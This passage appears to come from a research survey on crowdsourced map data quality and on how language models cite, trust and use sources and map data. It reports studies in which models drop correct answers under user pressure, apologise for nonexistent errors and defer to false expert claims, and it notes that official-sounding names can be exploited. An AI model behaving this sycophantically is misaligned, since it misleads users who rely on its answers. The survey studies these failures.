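The values of r are invented, and real ones must vary a lot with both the error and the contributor. A misspelt capital city is far easier to notice than a wrong closing time. One resident who checks the whole village every year and fixes 90% of the errors would cut the expected wait from 25 years to about 13 months, as much as 45 casual visitors with r = 0.02 would. The average number of contributors may therefore matter less than whether a place has one such person.

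AI systems could also reduce the number of contributors. A visitor who checks the clinic's closing time on OpenStreetMap and finds it already closed when they arrive can correct the entry on the spot, but someone who got the time from a chatbot may not know that it came from OpenStreetMap or that anyone can edit the map.

### Twenty years of American back roads

In 2007 and 2008, volunteers loaded TIGER, the US Census Bureau's road data, into OpenStreetMap. Within months, the map of the United States went from mostly empty to having roads in every county. The Census Bureau had built TIGER to help its staff find households, so the order of the streets mattered more than their exact position. In many rural counties, the roads were tens of metres out of place, and sometimes much more. The import also labelled some farm tracks and private drives as residential streets, and included some roads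 that didn't exist.

The importers gave the roads a tag, tiger:reviewed=no, for mappers to remove after checking them. Mappers soon corrected most city streets, but many rural roads had nobody to check them, and more than a decade later millions still had the tag. That count somewhat overstates the problem, because mappers often fix a road and forget to remove the tag. Still, the tag is one of the few places where OSM openly records that a person may never have checked an entry.

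The Census Bureau improved the road positions in its data before the 2010 census. OpenStreetMap had imported an older edition of that data, so in counties with few mappers it kept errors that the Bureau had corrected. If the two sources disagree about where a rural road runs, the newer official data may well be the better choice.

### How fast vandalism disappears

Vandalism in prominent places usually disappears quickly. In August 2018 a vandal replaced New York City's name in OSM with an antisemitic slur, and volunteers removed it within hours. But Mapbox, which supplies maps to many apps, had copied the edit into its own data, and about three weeks later the slur appeared in Snapchat and other apps. Any system that keeps a copy of OSM runs this risk, because corrections to the original don't reach the copy until its next update.

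Software helps volunteers look for damage. Programs such as Osmose and Keep Right flag features that break certain rules, and OSMCha collects suspicious changesets for review. Researchers have also trained models to recognise vandalism, but Gheyas and colleagues note that these models depend on hand-labelled examples and can miss new kinds of attack. At least one learned from vandalism that its developers had made up. Someone still has to look at each flagged edit, and there are often more of them than volunteers can handle, so some remain unresolved for a long time.

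Figures for how fast vandalism disappears can also be too optimistic, since they include only the cases that someone found. Suppose vandals damage ten entries. Mappers repair eight of them in cities within a day, while two in remote villages go unnoticed for years. The average time to repair, calculated from the repaired cases, is less than a day, and the two worst cases don't affect it at all. Goodchild and Li imagine someone naming an obscure feature after themselves for this very reason. (Deliberate attacks on the documents that AI systems retrieve need other defences, such as limits on the influence of any one source.)

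### Remote mapping without local checks

Mapping from aerial images can fill an empty region quickly, but it doesn't provide anyone to maintain the map. It also makes the edit history weaker evidence of accuracy. In humanitarian projects, a second volunteer often reviews the first one's work. This catches missed buildings and sloppy outlines, but both volunteers usually look at the same image. If the image is out of place, or a barn looks like a house, both may make the same mistake. The edit history then shows two versions by two editors, even though neither has visited the building. Software that suggests roads or buildings for mappers to accept worsens the problem because one person can approve hundreds of objects in a session.

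A system could allow for this if the data showed whether a mapper had visited the place or only traced it. OSM has a source tag for this, but mappers have used it unevenly. In September 2010, Mooney and colleagues looked for tags that described or credited the source of lines and areas in a dozen European countries and regions. In Austria, 49% of the tagged features had one. The share was no higher than 5% anywhere else, and it was 0.1% in Brittany, where mappers had imported a large amount of official land-cover data. Mappers now more often record the source once for a whole changeset, so a system has to check the changeset as well as the feature to find it.

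Weigell expects the imbalance between rich and poor regions to last until active local communities form, at least for subjects outside the mainstream, because aid projects focus on basics such as roads and buildings. In the survival model, remote mapping adds entries without raising N.

### Small Wikipedias

Wikipedia has the same problem in its smaller language editions, some of which have only a few active editors who speak the language well. On the English edition, a program called ClueBot NG automatically removes much obvious vandalism, and thousands of editors keep watchlists of articles they care about. Gheyas and colleagues found that even there, niche articles may get too little review.

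The Scots Wikipedia is the best-known case. An American teenager who didn't speak Scots wrote more than 20,000 of its articles over about seven years, mostly in English with Scots-looking words and spellings. The teenager meant well and had become an administrator. Few Scots speakers were reading closely enough to object, and the problem became widely known only in August 2020, when someone described it on Reddit. By the usual measures, the teenager was a trustworthy contributor, with a long record, a high rank and few reverted edits.

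Machine translation lets people fill a Wikipedia edition much faster. When Kenneth Wehr, a German who had learned Greenlandic, took over running the Greenlandic Wikipedia, he found that people who didn't speak the language had written nearly all of it, many of them with translation software. He deleted most of the articles, but new machine-made ones kept arriving, and in 2025 Wikimedia's language committee agreed to his request to close the edition.

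An error in such an edition can also spread beyond it. Greenlandic has fewer than 60,000 speakers and little text online, so Wikipedia makes up a large part of the text available for training language models and translation programs in it. If a program is trained on bad machine translations, it will produce more of them, and someone who doesn't speak the language may then add those to Wikipedia.

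## Which sources language models cite and believe

How far errors like these spread depends partly on how AI systems choose their sources. A search system retrieves a set of pages, cites some of them, and writes an answer that some pages influence more than others. It may cite a page that had little influence on the answer, for example by citing a forum thread but taking every sentence from Wikipedia. Audits of real products mostly count citations because they are easy to collect. To find out what influenced an answer, researchers have to change a source and see whether the answer changes.

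### What search systems cite

Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Bubbles*, put 11,000 questions that people had once typed into Google to five systems. One was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, without web access. "Search GPT" was the same model with web search. The others were Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above its search results), ordinary Google Search, and Perplexity's search service with a Grok model. Wikipedia was the most cited domain, but the systems differed widely in their other sources:

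| | Search GPT | Google AI Overviews | Ordinary Google results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with Wikipedia among the sources | 49% | 28% | 81% |
| Share of citations: encyclopedias and reference works | 27.3% | about 10% | about 10% |
| Share of citations: news | 7.2% | 2.4% | 1.7% |
| Share of citations: social platforms and forums | 0.1% | 8.5% | 13.4% |

Government and institutional sites made up roughly 7% to 9% of citations in all three products. Only about a quarter of the domains that Search GPT cited most were also among Google's most cited, so a finding about one product may not hold for another.

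A finding about one product may not hold for another from the same company. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of answers about mental health, found that government and public bodies made up 26.4% of ChatGPT's citations in English, compared with 70.6% for gpt-5.4-mini, which was tested through OpenAI's developer interface. Huang and colleagues also used the developer interface, so their figures for Search GPT are weak evidence about what people see in ChatGPT.

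### AI-generated pages among the citations

In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) audited the ordinary web versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity with 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. Of the citations to the 25 most cited domains, a third went to government sites and 15% to Wikipedia. They then ran the text of 19,154 cited pages through Pangram, an AI-writing detector, which classified about 16% of the pages as AI-generated. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

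The true share is probably higher, because in a check Pangram wrongly flagged none of 200 texts by people but missed 31% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated text. The detector doesn't measure accuracy, and a page written by AI isn't necessarily wrong.

Only 2.9% of the AI-generated pages came from the 25 most cited domains. The rest came from thousands of sites that the systems rarely cited. Answers about remote places probably depend more on such sites, because well-known sites have little information about those places. The audit can't confirm this because it excluded questions specific to countries other than the United States.

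### Which comments reach an answer

Reddit Answers, the AI search tool of the discussion forum network Reddit, draws only on Reddit posts. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) turned posts from 20 advice forums into 10,000 short questions and asked Reddit Answers each one three times. They also downloaded the full discussions behind the answers to compare the comments the system selected with those it did not.

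The system strongly favoured direct replies to the original post and comments that were already prominent. Prominence depends partly on votes, which are some evidence of quality, but early comments and those near the top also get more votes because more people see them. The system also favoured formal comments and direct instructions over personal accounts, and its answers used "I" far less than the comments they drew on. For the clinic's closing time, this preference could exclude the best evidence, one person's report of finding the door locked at half past four.

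Retrieval was less stable for questions from small forums. When Goyal and colleagues repeated a question from a large forum, the system returned exactly the same sources 41.8% of the time, compared with 24.6% for questions from small forums. When the sources were the same, the answers usually were too, so nearly all the variation came from retrieval.

About two-thirds of the posts retrieved for questions from small forums came from larger ones. A question from the New Zealand personal finance forum could therefore get an answer based on advice for another country. In a sample of 589 questions, only 5% of the retrieved posts matched the question more closely than the post it came from. (This comparison favours the original post, because the researchers had written the question from it.)

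### Cited but little used

Huang and colleagues also measured how much of each cited source ended up in the answer. They split about 1,100 answers from each system into single factual statements and had a language model estimate how well each cited page supported each statement. In Google's AI Overviews, social media and forum pages scored 22.1 percentage points below the average source in the same answer, while Wikipedia scored 5.4 points above it. Government pages scored 3.5 points below average in AI Overviews and 4.2 points below in Search GPT, so answers may also rely less on official pages than the citations suggest.

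The size of the forum gap is uncertain. The method scored each page by its best-matching passage, which gives long pages more chances to match. When Huang and colleagues averaged over all passages instead, the disadvantage of short pages almost disappeared. Forum pages are often short, so length may explain some of the 22 points. The method also can't identify which page a statement came from if two pages support it.

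Access to search made the answers sound more certain. Tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" made up 2.5% of the words from GPT-4o-mini without search, 1.5% with search, and 1.0% in AI Overviews. The two GPT-4o-mini figures are the cleaner comparison because AI Overviews use a different model. Words such as "always" and "definitely" also became rarer, but by less, so the balance shifted towards confidence. Some of this confidence may be justified, since an answer based on a good source needs less hedging. It would be misleading where sources disagree about, for example, a closing time and the answer gives only one time.

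### An experiment with invented sources

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) invented both the facts and the sources to isolate the effect of who wrote a source, since real sources also differ in style, age and content. They tested 13 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters.

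The experiment used 7,440 pairs of conflicting tables about fictional subjects, such as people, buildings and events. The two tables in a pair differed in one detail, such as a person's date of birth, and both versions were equally plausible. Because the subjects were fictional, the models couldn't have learned the right answer in training. Each table could carry the name of an invented government agency, newspaper, private person or social media user. The model had to choose between the two versions, A and B.

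Schuster and colleagues recorded the probability that the model gave to each option, first without sources and then with them. The preference for A's source over B's is

SP = P(A | sources shown) − P(A | no sources shown)

Suppose a model gives A a probability of 50% when neither table has a source, and 70% when A comes from a government agency and B from a social media user. The preference for the agency is then 20 percentage points. Subtracting the probability without sources removes any preference for A itself. The researchers also presented every pair in both orders, since models often favour an option because of its position, and averaged the results over all pairs.

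All 13 models favoured a table with a source over one without. When both tables had sources, the models overall preferred government, then newspapers, then individuals, with private people and social media users ranked close together. Eleven of the models ranked both government and newspapers above both kinds of individual. Models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and social media users with more followers. Academic titles, age and gender had only weak effects.

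The models also showed these preferences when they could choose "Can't be answered", the sensible reply to two equally plausible tables from unknown sources. Most models gave that option a low probability. The OLMo-2 models gave it about 1% or less, but Qwen2.5 32B gave it 59% without sources and 46% with them.

### When a claim appears twice

Repetition bias is a model's tendency to favour a claim because it appears more than once in its input. Schuster and colleagues tested it by setting one table from a government agency against a claim from social media, which they presented in three ways:

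| Support for the social media claim | Average change in preference | Favoured source |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different users | 33.9 points | Social media |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 points | Social media |
| One table that names two users as its sources | 6.2 points | Government |

In both cases with two tables, all 13 models switched to the social media claim. Two users who agree may be independent witnesses, which is some reason to believe them, whereas a second copy from the same user adds no evidence. Yet the copy had about five times the effect of naming a second user, so the models responded mainly to repeated text rather than to the number of people behind it. Repeating an unsourced table was also enough to make most models favour it over a sourced one.

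This makes copied errors, such as Sandy Island, a particular risk for systems that retrieve many pages on the same subject.

### Attempts to reduce repetition bias

Schuster and colleagues first tried instructing the models to assess the credibility of the sources behind each option, adding that "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." This weakened the bias, but usually not enough to restore the original order of sources.

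Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, worked better. The researchers kept one copy of Gemma-3-4B unchanged as a teacher and trained a second copy, the student, to ignore repetition. The student learned to reduce this loss:

loss = 0.2 × D(teacher without repetition, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher without repetition, student with repetition)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term keeps the student's ordinary source preferences close to the teacher's. The second trains the student to give the same answer when a table appears twice as the teacher gives when the table appears once.

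The training examples used only newspapers and private people as sources, while the test used government agencies and social media users. The training, combined with an instruction to consider credibility, cut the effect of repetition from 45.9 points to 9.6, or by 79.2%, when a government table was paired with one that had no source. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government table. When the government table was paired with one from a social media user, the effect of repetition fell by 78.3%.

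The result shows that training can greatly reduce the bias, but it comes from one small model and neat tables that were exact copies, which software could have deleted. Real web pages often reword a claim or combine it with new information, which makes copies harder to find, and the training may not work as well on them.

### Familiar names

Real sources also have reputations that models may have learned in training. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-4.1-Mini and several small open-weight models. Each model saw two versions of the same news story under the names of different outlets and was asked which had higher journalistic standards. The content was equivalent, so a consistent choice had to come from the outlet's name. The larger models generally had stronger preferences, and models with strong preferences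 mostly agreed with one another.

In a second test, models chose among real left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles about 3,855 events. When Khan and colleagues swapped the outlets' names, the choices shifted noticeably. The models chose right-leaning articles more often when these carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Telling the models not to favour any source had little effect and sometimes strengthened the preference.

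A specific instruction was more effective. In a task about choosing an Amazon seller, GPT-4.1-Nano picked the cheapest offer 48.4% of the time without guidance and 70% when told to prioritise price. This suggests that, in a map system, telling a model to use the most recently checked record might work better than telling it to be unbiased.

Preferences also varied with the subject. Models chose papers attributed to the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the topic was health, but 19% of the time when it was computer vision. This is encouraging, because a source's reliability depends on the kind of fact.

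Asking a model which sources it trusts is a poor way to predict its choices. Khan and colleagues found that stated and observed preferences matched closely in some cases and hardly at all in others. In 38 of 195 comparisons in the experiment with invented sources, the model showed a significant preference for one source when asked about credibility and for the other when resolving a conflict.

### Results on newer models

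*Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (Lee, 2026) tested eight models in March and April 2026, mostly small ones such as GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 3 Flash Lite. Each model chose between ten kinds of source in dilemmas it had written itself. Six ranked government first. DeepSeek V3.2 ranked international bodies slightly ahead of government, while Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked government sixth and the people directly affected first. All eight ranked anonymous crowdsourced material last. This category included Wikipedia and Reddit, and would probably include OpenStreetMap. Search systems still cite Wikipedia more than any other site, which is another reason not to infer a system's citations from its model's rankings.

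Another test included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, asked 5,000 multiple-choice questions in English and four Indian languages. They then repeated each question with one extra sentence, such as a statement that a subject expert had chosen a particular wrong option. The table shows how often a model that had first answered correctly switched to that option:

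| Model | "A subject expert" | "Most people" | A source "correct 20% of the time" | A source "correct 90% of the time" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 17.0% | 9.1% | 7.4% | 9.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.0% | 12.9% | 2.6% | 20.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 66.0% | 9.1% | 1.3% | 58.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 37.0% | 20.4% | 27.3% | 25.9% |

Overall, the expert caused a switch in 41.1% of cases, and the majority did so in 12.5%. Deferring to an expert on a hard question can be reasonable, and the models had no opportunity to reason or ask for evidence. The results for stated reliability are more worrying. Claude and Gemma gave more weight to the source described as more reliable, but GPT-5.4 and Qwen3 barely distinguished between a source that was usually wrong and one that was usually right.

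Models are even less sensitive to reliability when they have to judge it from a website's name. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 models, including GPT-5, questions with numerical answers, then told each model that a certain news site had given a different figure and measured how far the model changed its answer. The size of the change correlated at only 0.03 with the site's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity. GPT-5 was much better than older models at keeping a correct answer, but no better at telling reliable sites from unreliable ones. Asking models to rate the site before they answered raised the correlation with reliability to only about 0.09.

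These results are consistent with the preference for government sources, since a model may respond strongly to the difference between an agency and a social media user but hardly at all to the difference between two news sites. Ashkinaze and colleagues also found that models knew far more about OECD countries, which are mostly rich, than about others. Models made the best use of outside claims on the question sets where they were already most accurate. If this pattern holds for maps, retrieval will help least with the places models know least about.

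Authoritative style can also mislead newer models. In Pradhan and Goley's *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, had to combine four conflicting estimates in a workplace chat. One source reported a customer survey of 2,400 people with a 95% confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide. For a share near 75%, the interval should be about

2 × 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400) ≈ 3.5 percentage points

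All six models nearly always spotted this error when they reviewed the claim alone, but they seldom questioned it in the group chat. Across the three subjects tested, adding impossible statistics to a plausible description of methods increased a source's influence about 74% as much as adding valid statistics did. Warnings to check the numbers reduced trust in valid statistics too.

OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models since these tests, and there is even less evidence on how repetition affects their models. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) had models read a simulated news feed and then rate claims from it. The effect of repetition varied by model, and GPT-5-nano didn't rate repeated claims as truer and was mildly sceptical of them. So the bias isn't universal, but a result from one small OpenAI model is little evidence about larger ones or about how models handle conflicts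 between retrieved pages.

### Is a preference for institutions a good default?

Official lists are harder to tamper with and often better at recording which clinics exist, so a mild preference for them makes sense when a system has no other information about its sources. But the models in the experiment by Schuster and colleagues favoured invented agencies because of their names, so the learned preference doesn't depend on a record of accuracy.

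Schuster and colleagues don't recommend the order they found. They think trusting institutions is generally good, but write that "there exists no perfect, context-free source hierarchy" for models to follow. Powerful interests can capture institutions, and marginalised people may be more credible than an official account that leaves them out. They also cite a 1951 study in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Khan and colleagues also decline to call source preferences good or bad in general.

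The results for academic journals suggest that models can adjust their source preferences to the subject. A system designer would have to test whether a model can also make a finer judgement, such as trusting the ministry's register more on a clinic's licence than on its closing time.

A preference based on names is also easy to exploit, because anyone can put an official-sounding name at the top of a page. Models don't always recognise the real source when its name appears in a different form. GPT-4.1-Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name, but 53% under its X handle. The preference is safer if the retrieval system verifies where a record came from and supplies the label itself.

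Repetition may override even a model's well-founded preference among sources. For a village, the search results might include one current ministry record and three travel sites that copied the same old OSM entry. A model with strong repetition bias may then favor the copied information, unless the system identifies the copies' common origin before writing the prompt.

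## How well language models use map data they are given

A system that looks things up in a single map avoids the problem of several copies of the same claim, but its model can still misread the map data, ignore it, or abandon it when the user disagrees. Researchers have begun to measure how often this happens, mostly by checking the model's answers against the map.

### Faithful answers can be wrong

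Faithfulness to map data is different from accuracy. If OSM lists a clinic's closing time as six o'clock but the clinic closes at five, a model that answers "six" is faithful to the map but wrong. A model that ignores the map could still answer "five" correctly from memory.

Let a be the share of answers that agree with the map, m the share of map entries that are right, and h the share of the remaining answers that happen to be right. If the model is as faithful to wrong entries as to right ones, then

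share of answers that are right = a × m + (1 − a) × h

In LimoBench, GPT-6 Luna agreed with the map 99.3% of the time. If a model agrees that often and 80% of the map's entries are right, between 79.4% and 80.1% of the model's answers are right, whatever the value of h, so only a better map can make them much more accurate.

### A test in Chicago, Paris and Hanoi

Perez tested whether fairly small open-weight models keep to map data when a user contradicts them. For one point in each of three cities, software worked out the area a person could reach by walking up to 800 metres along the streets in Chicago, 400 in Paris and 300 in Hanoi. It counted the buildings and places OSM records there, and took the number of residents from a grid of modelled population for 2021. It also calculated figures such as density, because language models are unreliable at arithmetic and distances.

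The models received only the finished figures, in a short "spatial brief", with a glossary that explained each one. The instructions told them to rely on the brief first, to use general knowledge only where the brief was silent, and not to contradict it. Each model then answered three questions in one conversation. The third contained a false premise:

| City | False premise | Evidence against it in the brief |
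|---|---|---|
| Chicago | There are supermarkets within an easy walk | No supermarket among 119 places |
| Paris | This is one of the calmer, lower-density parts of the city | About 26,800 residents per square kilometre |
| Hanoi | Hardly anyone lives here away from the shops | About 40,500 residents per square kilometre |

Perez ran each conversation ten times with 16 configurations of 11 models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. Five of the models ran both with and without a "thinking" mode, in which they write out their reasoning before answering. The repeats were needed because the same model could reject a premise in one run and accept it in the next.

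Perez then had the answers split into single claims and labelled by source and correctness:

| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| From the brief | Restates or fairly interprets the brief | Misreads the brief |
| From elsewhere | True or defensible outside knowledge | False, unsupported, or contrary to the brief |

If outside knowledge conflicts with the brief, the brief takes precedence. A true statement about a shop missing from OpenStreetMap could therefore count as a hallucination. This is the right rule for measuring faithfulness to the brief, but the scores don't measure whether statements are true.

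Claude Fable 5.1 labelled the claims. In a check on 2,203 of them, its labels matched a human annotator's 85% of the time, though less often on answers to the false-premise question.

### Which models resisted the user

An answer scored one point if it rejected the premise with evidence from the brief. It scored half a point if it hedged, contradicted itself or rejected the premise without that evidence, and nothing if it accepted the premise. As a share of the maximum, the scores were:

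| Family | Chicago | Paris | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (2 configurations) | 100% | 100% | 28% |
| Qwen3 (8) | 94% | 51% | 17% |
| Llama 3 (3) | 13% | 21% | 8% |
| Gemma 3 (3) | 17% | 2% | 2% |
| All 16 | 65% | 43% | 14% |

Half of the configurations were Qwen3, so the overall figures depend heavily on that family.

A model's family and generation mattered more than its size. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 1.7 billion parameters, scored 10 out of 30 across the three cities without thinking mode, while Gemma 3 with 12 billion scored 4 and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion scored 2. Gemma 4, released 15 months after Gemma 3, scored nearly six times as high at the same size. Resistance to false premises can evidently improve quickly, so these results are weak evidence about the much larger models in current assistants.

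Some models read the brief correctly but later backed away from their correct answers. Llama 3.1 stated in its first two Chicago answers that the brief listed no supermarket, but in eight of ten runs it then accepted the supermarkets the user mentioned. Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters also read the Chicago brief accurately, but in six of ten runs its third answer apologised for a nonexistent error and called its earlier correct answer "flawed". A test that only asked models to report the brief's contents would have missed this weakness.

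The two smallest models, with a billion parameters each, had trouble reading the brief. Only 39% to 40% of their claims were correct and based on it. For example, they mistook car parks for convenience stores and misreported Hanoi's population density as "48 people per km²".

### How a caveat became evidence in Hanoi

The premise about Hanoi was half true, because the Old Quarter is full of shops and tourists. According to the glossary, the population figure counted residents rather than workers or visitors, and in commercial or mixed-use areas it "can be low even where the place is busy". This caveat seemed to support the false half of the premise.

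The caveat described what can happen in such areas, but many models wrongly attributed to the brief a claim that few people lived in this one. Others called 7,131 residents a low number, although the area covered just 0.18 square kilometres. The Chicago area had 7,128 residents in nearly eight times the space. Some took the average of 4.8 residents per building as proof of commercial use, although the buildings were small, with an average footprint of 76 square metres.

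Thinking mode did not reliably help. The largest Qwen3 model scored 8.5 out of 10 in Hanoi without it and 2 with it, mostly because the written reasoning built on a misreading without correcting it. Across all three cities, thinking mode raised the scores of the two smallest Qwen3 models, but answers took 2.6 to 4.6 times as long.

The Hanoi result matters for attaching warnings about source quality to map data, because a model could turn a note that "OSM may be incomplete in rural areas" into a claim that OSM is incomplete in the village the user asked about. Perez expects longer, more hedged briefs to cause more of these errors. It might be safer for software to check whether a warning applies and include it, along with the local figure, only if it does, though Perez didn't test this.

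### No supermarket among 119 places

The Chicago brief listed only the types of place that OSM had recorded in the area. It left out supermarkets instead of listing zero, so the models had to infer from the missing category that there were none. The benchmark treats this inference as fact and gives full marks for telling the user that the area has no supermarkets.

In this neighbourhood, the inference is probably safe. Researchers had already documented the neighbourhood in studies of food deserts, areas where residents have poor access to fresh food. Mappers had also recorded smaller food outlets nearby, including four convenience stores and a fast-food restaurant, and a supermarket is larger and easier to notice. But the brief included no measure of how complete OSM's record of shops was. The list also covered only places within 800 metres on foot, so it would omit a supermarket 850 metres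 away even if OSM were perfect.

Now suppose the same software produces a brief for a small town where hardly anyone maps shops, and again it lists no supermarket. If 80% of such towns have one within walking distance and OSM includes only 30% of those, there is a 74% chance that this town has an unmapped one, by the formula for missing records. With figures of 30% and 95%, which may be closer to the Chicago case, the chance is only 2%. (All four inputs are invented.)

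A user in that town who mentions a supermarket may well shop there every week. A model trained to do well on the Chicago question would tell this user that there is no supermarket, and it would get full marks on the benchmark. A better answer would be that the map shows none, that few shops in the town are mapped, and that the user may be right. Under Perez's scoring, a hedged answer like this gets half a point. Resisting the user's claim is therefore good only where the map is likely to be more reliable than the user on that point.

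Perez suggests adding the walking distance to the nearest place of each type. This would solve the problem of the supermarket 850 metres away, but not that of the unmapped supermarket.

### Finding the right facts

Perez gave each model the data it needed, but an assistant usually has to find it first. In *MultiGlobeQA*, Böckling, Nosova and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy drops when a model has to search for its data. They generated 46,060 questions about 201 countries and territories from three knowledge graphs (databases that store facts as links between things), two of which were built from OSM.

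They tested nine models on a sample of 4,979 questions under several conditions. In one, the models had no outside help. In another, they could search the databases and write code to calculate the answer. In a third, which imitates perfect retrieval, they could still write code but received the correct facts at the start. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the models:

| Model | No help | Live search | Correct facts supplied |
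|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 18.5 | 49.0 | 65.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 14.7 | 47.0 | 63.3 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 16.5 | 29.5 | 57.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 22.7 | 29.5 | 60.2 |

Eight of the nine models were about half to three quarters as accurate with live search as they were when given the correct facts. But the models could answer some questions without help, and live search gave these eight between 18% and 66% of the possible improvement over that baseline. The ninth, GLM-4.7-Flash, usually ran out of steps before answering, even when given the facts.

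Depending on the model, at least one search came back empty on 17% to 44% of the questions, although the databases held the facts needed to answer them. So when an assistant finds no clinic, the map may still include one that its search missed.

The benchmark also has questions with false premises, such as those about a type of place that, according to the database, the region doesn't have. With live search, four models rejected 62% to 84% of these premises, but they declined to answer 11% to 27% of comparable answerable questions. As in Chicago, some of the "false" premises may be true because nobody has mapped the places in question. Böckling and colleagues acknowledge that their answer key inherits the gaps and errors of its sources.

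### Lower scores for poorer regions

All nine models, when given the correct facts, were 2.3 to 9.0 percentage points less accurate on questions about low-income countries than on questions about high-income ones. Böckling and colleagues adjusted for the mix of question types, so harder questions about poor countries probably don't explain the gap. Accuracy didn't rise steadily with income, however, and most models did best on middle-income countries. With live search, the gap between rich and poor countries had no consistent direction.

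The cause is unclear. The supplied facts were typically 1.4 times as long for high-income countries, which may have given the models more information to use. Or the models may have learned more about those places during training.

Missing map data can't directly explain why the models disagreed with the answer key, because the key came from the same data. If maps of poorer countries also contain more errors, the gap in real-world accuracy between richer and poorer countries would be wider than the benchmark shows.

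### The same map with different tools

Even when given the right facts, the best of the nine models answered only about two thirds of the questions correctly. Calculations caused much of the difficulty. On average, the models scored 86% on questions about coordinates and 85% on directions, but 11% on questions about the codes that some software uses to label square or hexagonal areas of the Earth's surface. Few people ask an assistant for such codes, so the overall score probably understates how well the models would handle everyday questions. Newer models do better. In a 109-question trial that supplied the correct facts, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 73.4% and Qwen3.8-27B with extended thinking scored 64.2%.

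Good tools can remove most of the remaining difficulty, as GPT-6 Luna's results in LimoBench suggest. The model scored 99.3% with one set of tools, but only 75.8% and 50.8% when Choudhary and colleagues connected it to two other sets using the same OSM data, mostly because those sets lacked tools for some of the tasks. A wrong answer from a map-based assistant is therefore weak evidence that the map is wrong.

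Everyday names also cause errors. People in West Lafayette call one building the Purdue Memorial Union, but OSM lists it as Purdue Student Union, so a literal search could miss it. On 12 questions that used nicknames or descriptions, GPT-6 Luna scored 95.8% at its lowest reasoning setting. In two of its three errors at the lower settings, it chose the wrong Starbucks next to a Chipotle.

Models make more mistakes when they have to write the database query themselves. In GS-QA, Saeedan and colleagues found that the best of three models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote a valid query for 89.7% of questions but answered only 44.2% correctly. For another 43.7%, the query ran but led to a wrong answer. Two of the 28 question types needed facts from Wikipedia, which this version of the system lacked. Errors from queries that run are hard to catch because the database returns a normal-looking result with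 no error message. Retrieving records by text similarity did even worse, because a search for a city's name usually failed to find records from that city.

Researchers use commercial maps as answer keys too. Dihan, Hassan and colleagues (2025), in *MapEval*, took their correct answers from the same Google Maps data that they gave to the models. The tests differ in how they handle information that the map lacks:

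| Test | Source of the answer key | Treatment of missing information |
|---|---|---|
| Perez | OSM and a population grid | Counts an unlisted supermarket as absent |
| MultiGlobeQA | Three databases, two built from OSM | Counts unrecorded places as absent |
| LimoBench | OSM | Asks only questions that have an answer in the map |
| GS-QA | OSM | Leaves out questions with no answer or an answer of zero |
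| MapEval | Google Maps | Includes some questions that the data can't answer |

Of the five tests, MapEval comes closest to testing whether a model recognises a gap in the map data it is given. On 20 such questions in text form, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 85% correctly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o each answered 40% correctly. All three models are now long out of date. None of the tests checks the answers against the places themselves.

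### Maps behind current assistants

Google sells developers a service that connects its Gemini models to Google Maps, which has information on more than 250 million places. The service was generally available by May 2026, according to Google's *Bringing the real world to your AI application using Firebase AI Logic* (2026). Google describes how it works:

1. The model decides whether map data would improve its answer.
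2. If so, the service searches Google Maps, using the user's coordinates if the app supplies them.
3. Google Maps returns matching places, with details such as addresses, opening hours and reviews.
4. The model writes an answer, and the service links passages of it to the places or reviews that support them.

The model may answer without using the map even if the developer has switched the service on, and the answer then has no map sources. When the model does use the map, Google requires apps to show the sources directly after the text they support. Each source comes with a title, a link and an identifier, but the documentation doesn't list the date when anyone last confirmed the opening hours.

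Google's documentation is inconsistent about how much users can rely on the result. Google describes the retrieved data as "ensuring factual accuracy" in its guide for Gemini developers, but warns elsewhere that the information might differ from actual conditions. The warning is more accurate, because a link to Google Maps can show only that an answer matches the map.

Other companies' assistants use commercial data too. Claude's map content comes from Google Maps, according to Anthropic's *Use visual and interactive content on Team and Enterprise plans*. Claude turns the user's question into a generic search request, so the result depends partly on how it rewords the question. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT may share a user's location with other providers to get nearby business listings. Axios' *Yelp partners with ChatGPT to surface reviews* reported in July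 2026 that Yelp was licensing reviews, ratings, photos and business details for use in ChatGPT's answers, with Yelp's name and links attached.

These commercial sources also contain information from the public, such as Yelp's reviews. Google shows whether drivers have recently managed to charge at an electric vehicle station by combining their answers to questions in the app with reviews and signals from vehicles. A rural charger may have few visitors to report a fault, just as a village may have few mappers to correct OSM.

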